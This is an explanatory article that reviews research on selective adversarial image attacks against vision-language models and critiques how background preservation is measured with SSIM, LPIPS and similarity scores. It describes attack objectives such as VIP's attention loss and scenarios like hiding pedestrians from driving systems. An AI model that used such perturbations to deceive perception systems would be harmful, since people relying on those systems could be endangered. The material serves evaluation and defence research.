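# Measuring whether adversarial images preserve background content

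## Attacks that change one object and leave the rest

An adversarial image is a picture with small, calculated changes that make a computer model give a different output. The original picture is called the clean image, and the two often look identical to a person. Early research dealt mostly with image classifiers, which output a single label such as "stop sign", so an attack either changed the label or failed. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text and outputs text, often a description of a whole scene. An attacker can therefore try to change how the model describes one object and leave the rest of the description alone.

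Researchers who present a selective attack must show that the target object has disappeared from the model's answers and that everything else remains. They can check for the object fairly simply by asking the model, for example, whether the picture contains a pedestrian. Checking the rest is harder because there is no natural list of what to check, so researchers usually rely instead on similarity scores between the clean and adversarial images, or between the model's descriptions of them.

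### From pixels to text

The adversarial image is x + δ, where x is the clean image and δ is the added change. The attacker fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest amount by which any pixel value may move. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so budgets are written as fractions of 255. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, explain that a budget of 4/255 permits a change of 1.6% of the full intensity range, and that at 1/255 each value can only drop one step, stay the same, or rise one step. Budgets vary a good deal between attacks. *ADVEDM* (2025), an attack on VLMs that guide cars and robot arms, uses 8/255, while Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, set no budget in their main experiments.

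To find δ, the attacker defines a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour approaches the desired one. The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each pixel to lower it. The attacker changes every pixel by a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats, often hundreds of times. Computing the gradient requires access to the internals of the model, or at least of one part of it. Without that access, the attacker computes δ on a substitute model and relies on it also working on the target model.

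Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe a typical VLM as an image encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder, often a version of CLIP, cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Many encoders add an embedding for the whole picture, called the CLS token. The projector converts the image embeddings into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model then generates an answer from the converted embeddings and the user's question. In Qwen3-VL, the main model that Zhang and colleagues attack, each two-by-two block of patches becomes one item in the language model's input, and each item always corresponds to the same place in the picture.

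Despite that fixed correspondence, the encoder's attention layers make it hard for an attacker to edit the patches showing the pedestrian without affecting anything else. These layers update each patch's embedding with information from other patches, so the embedding for a stretch of kerb also holds information about the person standing on it. In *V-Attack*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined this mixing in a CLIP encoder and found that randomly chosen patches drew on widely scattered, unrelated regions. They attribute the poor control of earlier attacks to this mixing, and cite a success rate below 10% for one method when it had to change three concepts in an image at once.

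Researchers compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) the value is 1, because they point the same way and differ only in length. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. CLIP also has a text encoder that places words in the same space as pictures, so the cosine between a street photograph and the word "pedestrian" roughly indicates whether the photograph shows one.

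### Wrecking the scene, replacing it, or editing it

An untargeted attack tries to make the model's output wrong in any way, while a targeted attack steers it toward an output chosen in advance, often without regard for the original content. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), which describes an early attack on image captioning, changed the caption of a photograph of a cake to "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee". It also tested attacks that counted as successful if the caption contained chosen keywords, even if the caption no longer mentioned the original content. At least 96% of these attempts succeeded.

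A selective attack has a stricter aim, which Daw, Chung and colleagues (2024) set out in *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images*. The model should caption the picture as if the target object had never been there, with the other content intact.

Some background can survive an attack that isn't designed to preserve it, though. Zhang and colleagues tried to replace one image's content with another's, and counted a success only when the model named the new object, confirmed it was present and denied that the old one was. At 4/255, 38.2% of image pairs met all three criteria, although the model confirmed the new object in 80.6%. Even a complete replacement could leave some of the original scene. In one example, the model described the substituted cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original dog photograph. A few surviving details are therefore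 weak evidence that a method is selective.

### Three meanings of a preserved background

"The background is preserved" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always separate them.

Visual preservation means that the picture looks the same to a person. Preservation for the attacked model means that the other content still appears in the output of the VLM the attacker used to compute the changes. Preservation across models means that this content also still appears in the output of VLMs the attacker did not use.

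The table uses an invented street scene with a pedestrian on a crossing, a red traffic light, and two waiting cars. The attacker wants to hide the pedestrian but keep the light and the cars, and computes the changes to the image on model A. Model B is a different VLM. Exactly one kind of preservation holds in each row.

| What a person sees | Model A's caption | Model B's caption | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
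| No difference from the clean image | "A snowy field at dusk" | "A crowded indoor market" | Visual preservation only |
| Heavy speckle that smears the cars and the light | "Two cars wait at a red light" | "A blurred brick wall" | Preservation for the attacked model only |
| Heavy speckle that smears the cars and the light | "An abstract pattern" | "A person crosses in front of two cars at a red light" | Preservation across models only |

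In the bottom row, Model B's output still includes the cars and the light, but it also includes the pedestrian, because the attack had no effect on that model. When an attack is tested on another model, preserved background content counts in the attacker's favour only if the target object disappears from that model's output too.

A person should still see the pedestrian, so the ideal adversarial image is identical to the clean one. The model's caption, however, should differ from the clean caption only by omitting the pedestrian.

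Most of the evidence in this literature comes from four measures. The first two measure visual preservation. SSIM (structural similarity index) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows, and higher values mean a closer match. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the distance between the features that a neural network computes for the two images, and lower values mean a closer match. The other two measure preservation for the attacked model. Image-encoder similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings that the VLM's own encoder gives the clean and adversarial images, so it measures preservation before the model generates any words. Caption similarity is the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the model's captions for the two images, so it measures preservation in the model's output.

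Brachemi Meftah and colleagues report all four. None of the four covers preservation across models unless someone recomputes the encoder or caption score for the adversarial image on a second VLM.

### Early work on segmentation and captions

The idea of hiding one object and leaving the rest unchanged predates today's VLMs. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked a network that assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of a street photograph. They looked for a single noise pattern that would remove pedestrians from the network's output for any photograph in Cityscapes, a collection of urban driving scenes.

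The desired output was the network's own segmentation of the clean image with only the pedestrian pixels changed, each taking the label of the nearest background pixel. "Pedestrian pixels hidden" is the share of pixels labelled as pedestrian on the clean image that received another label after the noise was added. "Background pixels preserved" is the share of the remaining pixels that kept their label. With a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the noise hid 92% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 86% of background pixels on photographs it had not been fitted to.

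The comparison uses the network's output from before the attack, not the true contents of the street. If the network had already mistaken a wall for a building, repeating the mistake counts as preservation. This is sensible because it separates the damage done by the attack from errors the network made anyway. Later work on captions often takes the same approach.

Metzen and colleagues also showed a trade-off between preserving the background and hiding pedestrians. When their loss gave pedestrian pixels no extra weight, the noise preserved 96% of the background but hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels. The 92% and 86% came from a loss weighted almost entirely towards pedestrian pixels. The task was difficult partly because one noise pattern had to work for all photographs. Noise fitted to each photograph separately achieved both aims almost perfectly.

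A share of pixels is still an unreliable guide to how much content survives. The photographs were 1,024 by 512 pixels, or 524,288 in all. A traffic light 10 pixels wide and 25 high would cover 250 of them, about 0.05%, so it could vanish and barely change the score. Conversely, a change in 14% of background pixels might be ragged edges around objects that all remain recognisable. Metzen and colleagues thought that a person who looked closely at the altered segmentation would probably become suspicious, because it was patchy.

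In a separate experiment in the same paper, the noise made the network output one fixed street layout whatever the photograph showed, though the original scene remained clearly dominant to a human viewer. The researchers then fed images with that noise to a second network, PSPNet. Its output's overlap with the true labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but overlap with the target layout was only 9.5%, so the noise disrupted PSPNet's output without steering it to the target.

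A few years later, *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal* (2020) applied selective removal to image captioning. The attack is meant to remove chosen words from a caption while the model still describes the remaining content accurately. Its loss has one term for removing the words and another for keeping the caption accurate. The paper also introduced a dedicated metric, Attack Quality, and a benchmark drawn from MS COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. On two captioning models, the attack removed 93.8% and 91.9% of target words, with captioning accuracy of 97.3% and 97.4%.

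Comparing those accuracies with the 86% from segmentation doesn't show that captions are easier to protect, because a segmentation network has to label every pixel, while a caption usually names only a few things. Anything omitted from the captions of both the clean and the adversarial image goes untested. In the street scene, the caption "two cars on a road" before and after the attack would look like perfect preservation even if the model could no longer find the traffic light when asked.

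### Why anyone wants selectivity

Some researchers want to protect privacy. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues consider photographs shared with a limited circle on social media, where a VLM run by someone else might extract private details. Blurring the private region would spoil the picture for the friends meant to see it. An adversarial change could in principle hide that region from the model while keeping the photograph readable for friends and the rest of it available for useful tasks such as captioning. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, also want the picture to stay readable for people, but they add the requirement that the model not invent a new object in place of the hidden one.

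An attack can protect privacy without being selective. The method in *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) makes models refuse to analyse an image at all, which protects the private parts but also blocks every legitimate use. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) select by question instead of by object. Their changes should block "How old is this woman?" and leave "Is there any building?" answerable. On BLIP-2, the model they attacked, the method turned 93.0% of answers to private questions into "Unknown", while 92.4% of answers to general questions stayed very close to the originals. An earlier method that tried to disrupt all questions kept only 43.1% of the general answers.

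Other researchers want a realistic picture of the threat, since an attack that ruins the whole output tends to be noticed. Metzen and colleagues imagined an adversary who hides pedestrians from an emergency braking system, and argued that the attack would draw least suspicion if every other class stayed the same. *ADVEDM* argues similarly that, in robots, an attack that destroys most of the model's description of a scene makes the system return an error and do nothing, whereas a change to one object can lead to a valid but wrong action. Daw and colleagues consider changes subtle enough that neither people nor any software that uses the caption would notice them.

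These motives require different evidence. An attack on a known driving system mainly needs evidence that the background is preserved for that system's model, and also for human viewers if people watch the camera feed. Someone who posts a photograph online cannot know which model will process it, so an attack meant to protect privacy needs results across several models, as well as evidence that the background looks the same to friends who view the photograph.

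Bai and colleagues ran the images they had made for BLIP-2 through LLaVA-1.5, another VLM, and 96.8% of general answers survived, more than on BLIP-2 itself. But only 10.4% of answers to private questions changed, against 93.1% on BLIP-2. General answers most likely survived because the changes to the images had very little effect on LLaVA-1.5. On InstructBLIP, 53.8% of private answers changed, and on MiniGPT-4, 37.3% did. Attacks can transfer when researchers design them to. Nie and colleagues computed their changes on several substitute encoders at once, and could then alter a single concept for models they had not used, including commercial ones such as GPT-4o.

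## One attack scored by all four measures

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues applied all four measures to their own attack, VIP, and to a rival attack on the same three VLMs. The rival did less harm according to SSIM and LPIPS, while VIP did less harm according to image-encoder similarity and caption similarity.

### How the two attacks work

In the encoder's attention layers, how much one patch takes from another depends on an attention weight, and what it takes comes from the other patch's value vector, a list of numbers derived from its embedding. VIP changes the pixels so that every patch gives less weight to the patches in the target region, and so that the value vectors of those patches shrink. In each layer it attacks, VIP minimises this loss, added up over the layer's parallel attention heads:

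Σ A(i, j) + λ Σ ‖V(j)‖

Here A(i, j) is the weight that patch i gives to patch j, and ‖V(j)‖ is the length of patch j's value vector. Patch j ranges over the target region and patch i over the whole image. The number λ sets how much the value vectors count and is 1 in the main experiments. The researchers also tested the attack with only the attention term and with only the value term.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues include background preservation in their formal goal, as a term that keeps the model's answers close to its answers on the clean image, but the loss they minimise omits that term. They rely instead on the attack staying local, so they attack only the first layer of LLaVA's encoder and the first 24 layers of the encoders in the other two models. In one of those two encoders, they found that patches attend mostly to themselves and their neighbours only up to about layer 24.

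The competing attack, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), comes from *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) and was designed to disrupt the whole scene. In every layer of a CLIP encoder, PRM lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial embeddings of each patch and of the CLS token. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it reduced the performance of more than 20 models that do segmentation, object detection, captioning or question answering.

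Brachemi Meftah and colleagues limited PRM to the patches in the target region so that it could serve as a baseline for selective attacks. They ran it once with its usual budget and once with an unlimited budget, like VIP's, and called the unlimited version PRM-U.

PRM is a weak baseline for image-encoder similarity because it is designed to lower the same kind of cosine that this measure uses. VIP could score higher than PRM on it and still do a lot of damage to the background.

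### Images, models and questions

The test set was 1,000 random photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The box around the labelled object in each photograph served as the target region. The three models were LLaVA 1.5, Instruct-BLIP, and BLIP-2 with the Flan-T5 XL language model (BLIP2-T5). Every model could detect every target before the attack.

The boxes covered 62% of the image on average for LLaVA and 63% for the other two models. BLIP2-T5's encoder cuts a picture into 256 patches, so about 160 belonged to the target and fewer than 100 to everything else. Such images have much less background to preserve than a street scene with one pedestrian.

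To test concealment, the researchers asked each model "Is there any [label] in the image?", with the object's name filled in. They chose a yes/no question because earlier work had found that models were harder to fool with yes/no questions than with open prompts. Both attacks ran for up to 1,500 steps, with a check every 100 steps, and stopped once the model no longer detected the object.

Neither answer to this question is fully reliable. A model may also answer "no" because the picture is too damaged for it to make out anything. A "yes" can be a guess. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, He, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed objects from images and found that VLMs often still reported them. Some of the "detected" targets in the VIP study may therefore be objects that the model inferred from the surroundings.

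For caption similarity, the researchers used three sentence encoders: Sentence-BERT (SBERT), the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and MPNet.

### Opposite rankings

On BLIP2-T5, the results were as follows. Caption similarity here is the SBERT score.

| Attack | Target still detected | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | Caption similarity | Image-encoder similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
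| PRM, with budget | 19.6% | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.114 | 0.165 |
| PRM-U, no budget | 14.3% | 0.776 | 0.238 | 0.056 | 0.102 |
| VIP, attention only | 14.1% | 0.895 | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.220 |
| VIP, attention and values | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 | 0.302 | 0.288 |

Measured by SSIM and LPIPS, PRM with a budget leaves the image almost unchanged, while the full version of VIP changes it visibly more. VIP scores much better than PRM on caption and encoder similarity. USE and MPNet give the four rows the same order as SBERT, and the ranking of PRM and VIP also reverses between the two pairs of measures on LLaVA and Instruct-BLIP.

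The budget accounts for the reversal, because at 8/255 no pixel value can move by more than about 3% of its range, which keeps SSIM close to 1 whatever happens inside the model. Without the budget, PRM loses this advantage, and the full version of VIP beats PRM-U on all four measures for all three models.

The two pairs of scores don't contradict each other. A person looking at a PRM image would probably see the original photograph, while BLIP2-T5 gives it a caption that has little in common with the original one. A paper that reported only SSIM and LPIPS would make PRM look excellent at preserving the background.

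The two kinds of measure also diverge within VIP. On BLIP2-T5, raising λ from 0 to 0.1, which adds the value vectors to the attack, increased caption similarity from 0.183 to 0.299 and reduced detection from 14.1% to 5.8%, but SSIM barely changed, from 0.895 to 0.894. Attacking 24 layers instead of only the first two raised SSIM from 0.517 to 0.893 but lowered caption similarity from 0.389 to 0.302.

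Brachemi Meftah and colleagues write in their abstract that VIP keeps the global meaning of the image intact, "as confirmed by high similarity scores". For the full attack, no caption or encoder score on any model exceeds 0.51. On BLIP2-T5 and Instruct-BLIP, these scores all lie between 0.28 and 0.39.

The researchers say the score should drop because successful concealment removes more than 60% of the image from the model's view. This is reasonable, since even a perfect caption of a hen photograph with the hen left out might mention only grass and a fence, and would differ a good deal from the clean caption. But the study has no score for such a caption, so a reader can't tell whether 0.302 reflects a clean removal or a badly damaged scene. The comparison with PRM shows only that VIP damages the description less than an attack designed to damage it.

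### High scores from failed attacks

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues concede that an excessively high similarity score would mean the attack had failed to hide the target, and some of their own variants are clear examples of this.

On LLaVA, the version of VIP that attacked only the value vectors had an SBERT caption similarity of 0.732, the highest in the paper, compared with 0.510 for the full attack. But the model detected 58.3% of the targets, compared with 1.7% under the full attack, and SSIM was only 0.665.

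The researchers looked at some of these images and captions by hand. The target regions appeared blurred, which explains the poor SSIM. In the captions, LLaVA had replaced the target with something related, such as "bird" for "hen" or "sea anemone" for "lionfish". The researchers attribute the high caption similarity to these substitutions, since a sentence encoder gives similar embeddings to sentences about similar things.

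If someone wants to hide a hen, a caption that says "bird" is close to a failure because it still reveals most of the information. The detection question can miss this, since a model may answer "no" about a hen and still describe a bird. The 0.732 average probably includes only images where the model answered "no", because the full attack's scores in the same comparison match the scores the researchers computed from those images alone. If so, the related substitutes raised the average among attacks that counted as successes.

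VIP failed in a different way when extended to 32 layers. BLIP2-T5 then detected 65.4% of the targets and Instruct-BLIP 79.1%. SSIM was 0.984 on both models, and caption similarity was 0.454 and 0.505, respectively. This setting had the best SSIM, LPIPS and caption similarity of all the layer settings the researchers tried on both models, because it changed very little, including the target.

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers list three ways an attack on a single image can fail:

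- The model detects the target.
- SSIM is below 0.7.
- The new caption is not similar to the old one.

Only SSIM has a numerical threshold. For caption similarity, a cut-off of 0.5 would be well above VIP's average on two of the three models, while a cut-off of 0.2 would be below its average on all three. Without numerical thresholds for the other tests, readers can't work out how many of the 1,000 images passed all three, and the paper doesn't give this total. Some settings fail the SSIM threshold on average, including PRM-U on LLaVA (0.670) and the value-only attack on the same model.

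Brachemi Meftah and colleagues say they relied on similarity metrics because inspecting every result by hand was impractical, and they expect better language models to take over the job. However, the explanation for the 0.732 came from their small manual check. They also suggest that later versions of the attack should account for how visible a change is in each part of the image, since VIP's changes show more in flat, uniform areas than in textured ones.

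### Scores from different images

The published caption and encoder similarities cover only images where the model failed to detect the target. Including images where the attack failed would reward weak attacks, because an attack that did nothing would leave every caption unchanged and score 1.

The restriction also means the attacks were compared on different sets of images. On Instruct-BLIP, VIP hid the target in 895 of the 1,000 images and PRM in 659, so at least 236 images count towards VIP's average but not PRM's. On BLIP2-T5, VIP hid the target in 939 images and PRM in 804.

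The effect could lower or raise VIP's average. PRM may have failed to hide some targets because they filled most of the photograph. Hiding those would leave the two captions with little in common, which would lower VIP's average. PRM may have failed on other targets because the setting suggested them, as a coop suggests a hen. If VIP kept the setting in the caption, those images would raise its average. Averaging only over images on which both attacks succeeded would remove the problem, but the paper doesn't give those averages.

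The researchers state no such restriction for SSIM and LPIPS. If those averages cover all 1,000 images, even the four scores for a single attack are based on different sets of images. The difference would be slight for VIP on LLaVA, because only 17 images failed. For PRM on Instruct-BLIP, about a third of the images would count towards SSIM but not caption similarity.

### A second set of scores for VIP

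Guesmi and Shafique later ran VIP and PRM as baselines for their attack, Background-Consistent Re-encoding (BCR), which makes the target region's embeddings resemble those of the background. They used the same three models and also drew 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. They report "semantic drift", which is 1 minus caption similarity. Their drift of 0.35 for VIP on Instruct-BLIP therefore means a similarity of 0.65, compared with the 0.302 that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues had reported.

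The gap isn't confined to that model or to VIP:

| Model | Attack | Caption similarity in the VIP study (SBERT) | Caption similarity in the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-BLIP | VIP | 0.302 | 0.65 |
| Instruct-BLIP | PRM | 0.147 | 0.56 |
| BLIP2-T5 | VIP | 0.302 | 0.68 |
| BLIP2-T5 | PRM | 0.114 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA | VIP | 0.510 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA | PRM | 0.375 | 0.61 |

All six scores are higher in the re-run, and PRM's rose more than VIP's on every model. VIP's lead over PRM on BLIP2-T5 shrank from 0.188 to 0.09. The two studies differed in at least four ways that could have affected the scores.

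One difference is that the original VIP experiments had no perturbation budget, while Guesmi and Shafique report a budget of 0.2 of the pixel range, or 51/255, for all the attacks they compared. When Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested VIP with the same budget, caption similarity on Instruct-BLIP fell to 0.180. By their figures, matching the budgets widens the gap, to 0.180 against 0.65. SSIM also fell, from 0.864 to 0.638, so the limited attack was both more visible and more damaging to the caption than the unlimited one.

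Image selection differed too. Guesmi and Shafique averaged over all test images, including those where the attack failed, and failures tend to raise the average. For VIP on Instruct-BLIP this effect can only be small, because the target disappeared from the caption in 93% of the images. Even if the other 7% had kept their captions word for word and scored 1, the successful ones would still need to average about 0.62 for the overall average to be 0.65. Failures could explain more of PRM's rise, since PRM hid only 66% of the targets on that model.

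The choice of sentence encoder is harder to assess, because Guesmi and Shafique don't name theirs. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' results show that different encoders can give identical captions very different scores. For PRM on BLIP2-T5, the score was 0.262 with USE and 0.114 with SBERT. The direction of the difference also varies. For VIP, USE gave a higher score than SBERT on Instruct-BLIP (0.386 against 0.302) but a lower one on LLaVA (0.424 against 0.510). Still, all three encoders gave VIP scores below 0.39 on Instruct-BLIP.

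Guesmi and Shafique asked for captions with "Describe this picture." and used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. They say they adopted VIP's prompts, but the text of the VIP paper doesn't include its caption prompt or decoding method. Prompts can change a caption's length and stock phrases, and a sentence encoder may score two long descriptions with the same opening as similar even when the objects in them differ.

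If the original measurements are right, the published numbers show that neither the budget nor the inclusion of failures fully explains VIP's gap on Instruct-BLIP. They can't separate the effects of the sentence encoder, the prompt, the decoding and any differences in the code. To isolate the effects of the encoder and the prompt, someone would have to score the same captions with both encoders and caption the same adversarial images with both prompts.

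For VIP on BLIP2-T5, the re-run reports an SSIM of 0.804 and an LPIPS of 0.175, the same three-decimal values that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues had published for a budget of 0.2. The re-run's other SSIM and LPIPS scores have only two decimals, so this pair may come from the earlier paper rather than a new measurement. If so, it isn't independent confirmation. On Instruct-BLIP, VIP's SSIM is 0.71 in the re-run, compared with 0.638 in the original study at the same budget.

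Guesmi and Shafique also tested both attacks on COCO, whose photographs usually contain several objects. PRM had higher caption similarity than VIP on all three models, scoring 0.63 to VIP's 0.52 on Instruct-BLIP. But PRM also hid fewer targets on COCO, 63% against VIP's 80% on Instruct-BLIP. Failed attacks that left captions unchanged may therefore explain some or all of PRM's lead in similarity.

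## SSIM and LPIPS: comparing the pictures

SSIM and LPIPS, the two measures on which PRM beat VIP, compare the clean image with the adversarial image and don't use the attacked VLM. The researchers who introduced each measure checked it against people's judgments of images, none of them adversarial. For SSIM they used compressed photographs, and for LPIPS they used small patches with blur, noise and similar faults.

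### The SSIM formula

The simplest way to compare two pictures is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between their corresponding pixels. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, pointed out that two distorted copies of a photograph can have the same MSE and look very different. They proposed comparing the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas instead.

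To compute SSIM, place a small window over the same spot in both images. Let x stand for the pixel values in the clean window and y for those in the adversarial one. The calculation needs the two means μx and μy, the two variances σx² and σy², and the covariance σxy, which is high when the pixels that are bright in one window are also bright in the other. Three terms follow from these numbers:

Luminance: l = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)

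Contrast: c = (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)

Structure: s = (σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3)

Each term equals 1 when the windows match in that respect. The constants keep the fractions stable in windows that are almost black or almost uniform, where the denominators would otherwise be close to zero. Wang and colleagues set C1 = (0.01L)², C2 = (0.03L)² and C3 = C2/2, where L is the data range. For ordinary 8-bit images L is 255, so C1 is about 6.5 and C2 about 58.5. They call these values "somewhat arbitrary" but found that other values made little difference in their experiments.

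The luminance term depends on the relative change in mean brightness. Raising the mean from 100 to 110 gives 0.995, while raising it from 20 to 30 gives 0.92. This roughly matches how people notice changes in light.

SSIM is the product of the three terms. Because C3 is half of C2, the top of the contrast fraction cancels against the bottom of the structure fraction, which leaves the covariance σxy on top of the second fraction:

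SSIM = [(2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)] × [(2σxy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)]

The second bracket is the contrast-structure term. If an attack raises about as many pixel values in a window as it lowers, the first bracket stays near 1, so the score depends almost entirely on the second.

The window covers 11 by 11 pixels and gives the most weight to those near its centre. It moves across the picture one pixel at a time, producing a map of local scores, and the published SSIM is the unweighted average of that map. Only identical images score exactly 1, and scores can fall below zero where light and dark have swapped places.

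Wang and colleagues used a photograph of a boat to show what the formula adds to MSE. They distorted the photograph in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. The version with uniformly shifted brightness had an SSIM of 0.990, and the blurred version had 0.705. In another test, they fixed the MSE at 2,500 and searched for the pictures with the highest and lowest SSIM. The highest scored 0.93 and kept the boat's local structure, while the lowest scored −0.54 and had its contrast reversed in places.

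### The same noise in flat and textured areas

Suppose an attack adds noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 9, which corresponds to a typical change of 3 brightness levels out of 255. If the noise has nothing to do with the picture, the adversarial window's variance is σx² + 9 and the covariance is still σx². The luminance term is 1, and the contrast-structure term becomes:

(2σx² + 58.5) / (2σx² + 9 + 58.5)

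For a flat patch such as clear sky, with a variance of 4, this is 66.5/75.5, or 0.88. For a textured patch such as foliage, with a variance of 900, it is 1,858.5/1,867.5, or 0.995. The noise is the same in both cases, but SSIM is designed to penalize it less in the textured patch because people notice a disturbance less against a busy background.

An attack's average SSIM depends on the photographs in the test set. The same noise lowers SSIM more in photographs of snowy streets than in those of forests, so SSIM values from papers that use different photographs aren't directly comparable, even if the perturbation budget is the same.

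A budget doesn't guarantee a high SSIM either. PRM scored 0.987 on BLIP2-T5 with a budget of 8/255, but an attack that used the full budget, randomly raising or lowering every pixel's brightness by 8 levels, would add noise with a variance of 64. The flat patch would then score 0.51 and the textured patch 0.97.

### Settings that change the score

Researchers often report SSIM without saying how they configured it. The table shows how some common choices affect the contrast-structure term for the flat patch with noise of variance 9.

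| Setting | Score for the flat patch |
|---|---|
| Pixel values 0 to 255, L = 255 (correct) | 0.88 |
| Pixel values 0 to 1, L left at 255 | above 0.99999 |
| Pixel values −1 to 1, L set to 1 instead of 2 | 0.72 |
| Pixel values 0 to 255, L set to 1 | 0.47 |
| Correct range, but each 2-by-2 block averaged first | 0.97 |

Setting the wrong data range, L, is the most damaging error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and L stays at 255, C2 is so much larger than any possible variance that almost every pair of images scores close to 1. Setting L to 1 for pixel values from 0 to 255 makes C2 too small to have any effect, which exaggerates noise in flat areas.

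Resolution affects the score because shrinking an image by averaging neighbouring pixels cancels some of the noise. Averaging blocks of four pixels cuts the variance of independent noise from 9 to 2.25 but hardly changes a smooth patch of sky. Wang and colleagues shrank their images this way before scoring them, so the step is legitimate, but a paper that includes it will report higher scores for fine-grained noise than one that doesn't.

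They also scored only the luminance of each image. Adding the other colour components made no significant difference for their compressed photographs, though they warned that this might not be true of colour images in general. Adversarial changes can alter red, green and blue separately. If an attack raised red and lowered blue so that overall brightness stayed the same, the image's luminance-only SSIM would be nearly 1, but its SSIM averaged over the three colour channels would be lower.

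Window shape has a smaller effect. Earlier versions of the measure used an 8-by-8 square window, which left blocky artefacts in the map of local scores, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with the Gaussian-weighted one.

### What the average hides

Suppose an attack badly damages a tenth of a picture, lowering local SSIM there to an average of 0.3, and leaves the rest untouched. The overall SSIM is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.93.

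Mild noise across the whole picture can produce the same SSIM score. If the noise has a variance of 9 and every patch of a moderately textured picture has a variance of about 30, every window scores about 0.93. A viewer would see slight grain in the noisy picture and a smeared area in the other. If that area contained the two waiting cars from the street scene, the background would have suffered serious collateral damage despite the identical score.

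Small objects have little effect on an image's average SSIM score. In a photograph of 1,024 by 512 pixels, a traffic light 10 pixels wide and 25 high affects only the windows centred on it or within 5 pixels of it, about 700 in all. If all of these windows scored zero, the average would fall by 0.0013.

The same arithmetic weakens fixed thresholds. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if SSIM fell below 0.7. A picture with a local SSIM of 0 over a quarter of its area and 1 everywhere else would score 0.75 and pass.

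The map of local scores contains the missing information. A paper could print the map, or report the lowest local scores or the share of windows below some value. Wang and colleagues mention giving regions different weights in the average, but they used equal weights, and most later work has done the same.

### The LPIPS formula

LPIPS compares the pictures after a neural network has processed them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) tested three networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs: SqueezeNet, AlexNet and VGG. Each network processes an image in layers. Each layer outputs a grid with a list of numbers at every position, one number per channel. A channel responds to some visual pattern, such as an edge at a particular angle.

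The calculation runs both images through the same network and takes the outputs of several layers, five in the case of VGG. It then does the following:

1. Scale the list at each position to length 1, for each image.
2. Subtract one image's list from the other's.
3. Multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, then square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in the layer.
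5. Add up the averages for all the layers.

In symbols:

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₕᵥ − ŷ′ₗₕᵥ)‖²

Here x is the clean image and x′ the adversarial one. Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l's grid, and h and v give the position in it. The scaled lists are ŷ and ŷ′, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Identical images score 0.

In a layer with two channels, the outputs at one position might be (3, 4) for the clean image and (4, 3) for the adversarial one. Scaled to length 1, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. This is twice 1 minus their cosine similarity of 0.96, so LPIPS without learned weights is proportional to cosine distance. With weights of 1 and 0.5, applied before squaring, the total falls to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

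The channel weights are fitted to human judgments. Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed participants a patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 answers and used some of them to fit the weights, 1,472 for VGG, while leaving the network itself unchanged. When they retrained the whole network on the answers instead, it did worse on the outputs of real image-processing software.

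Even without fitted weights, the three networks agreed with people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, averaged over six test sets. SSIM agreed 63.1% of the time, about the same as plain pixel distance at 63.2%. Guessing would score 50%, and a typical person would score 73.9%, because people often disagreed with one another. SSIM was at a disadvantage because the distortions included shifts and warps, which it wasn't designed to handle.

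The researchers used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep the meaning of the scene from influencing people's answers. Those answers set the weights in LPIPS, so the weights reflect judgements of texture, blur and colour rather than content, even though the networks can recognise objects.

### Settings and scale for LPIPS

An LPIPS score is hard to interpret without knowing which network produced it. AlexNet and VGG have different layers and different fitted weights, so their distances aren't on the same scale. Some researchers also use only part of the calculation. For example, in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) ran detectors that use only LPIPS's second layer.

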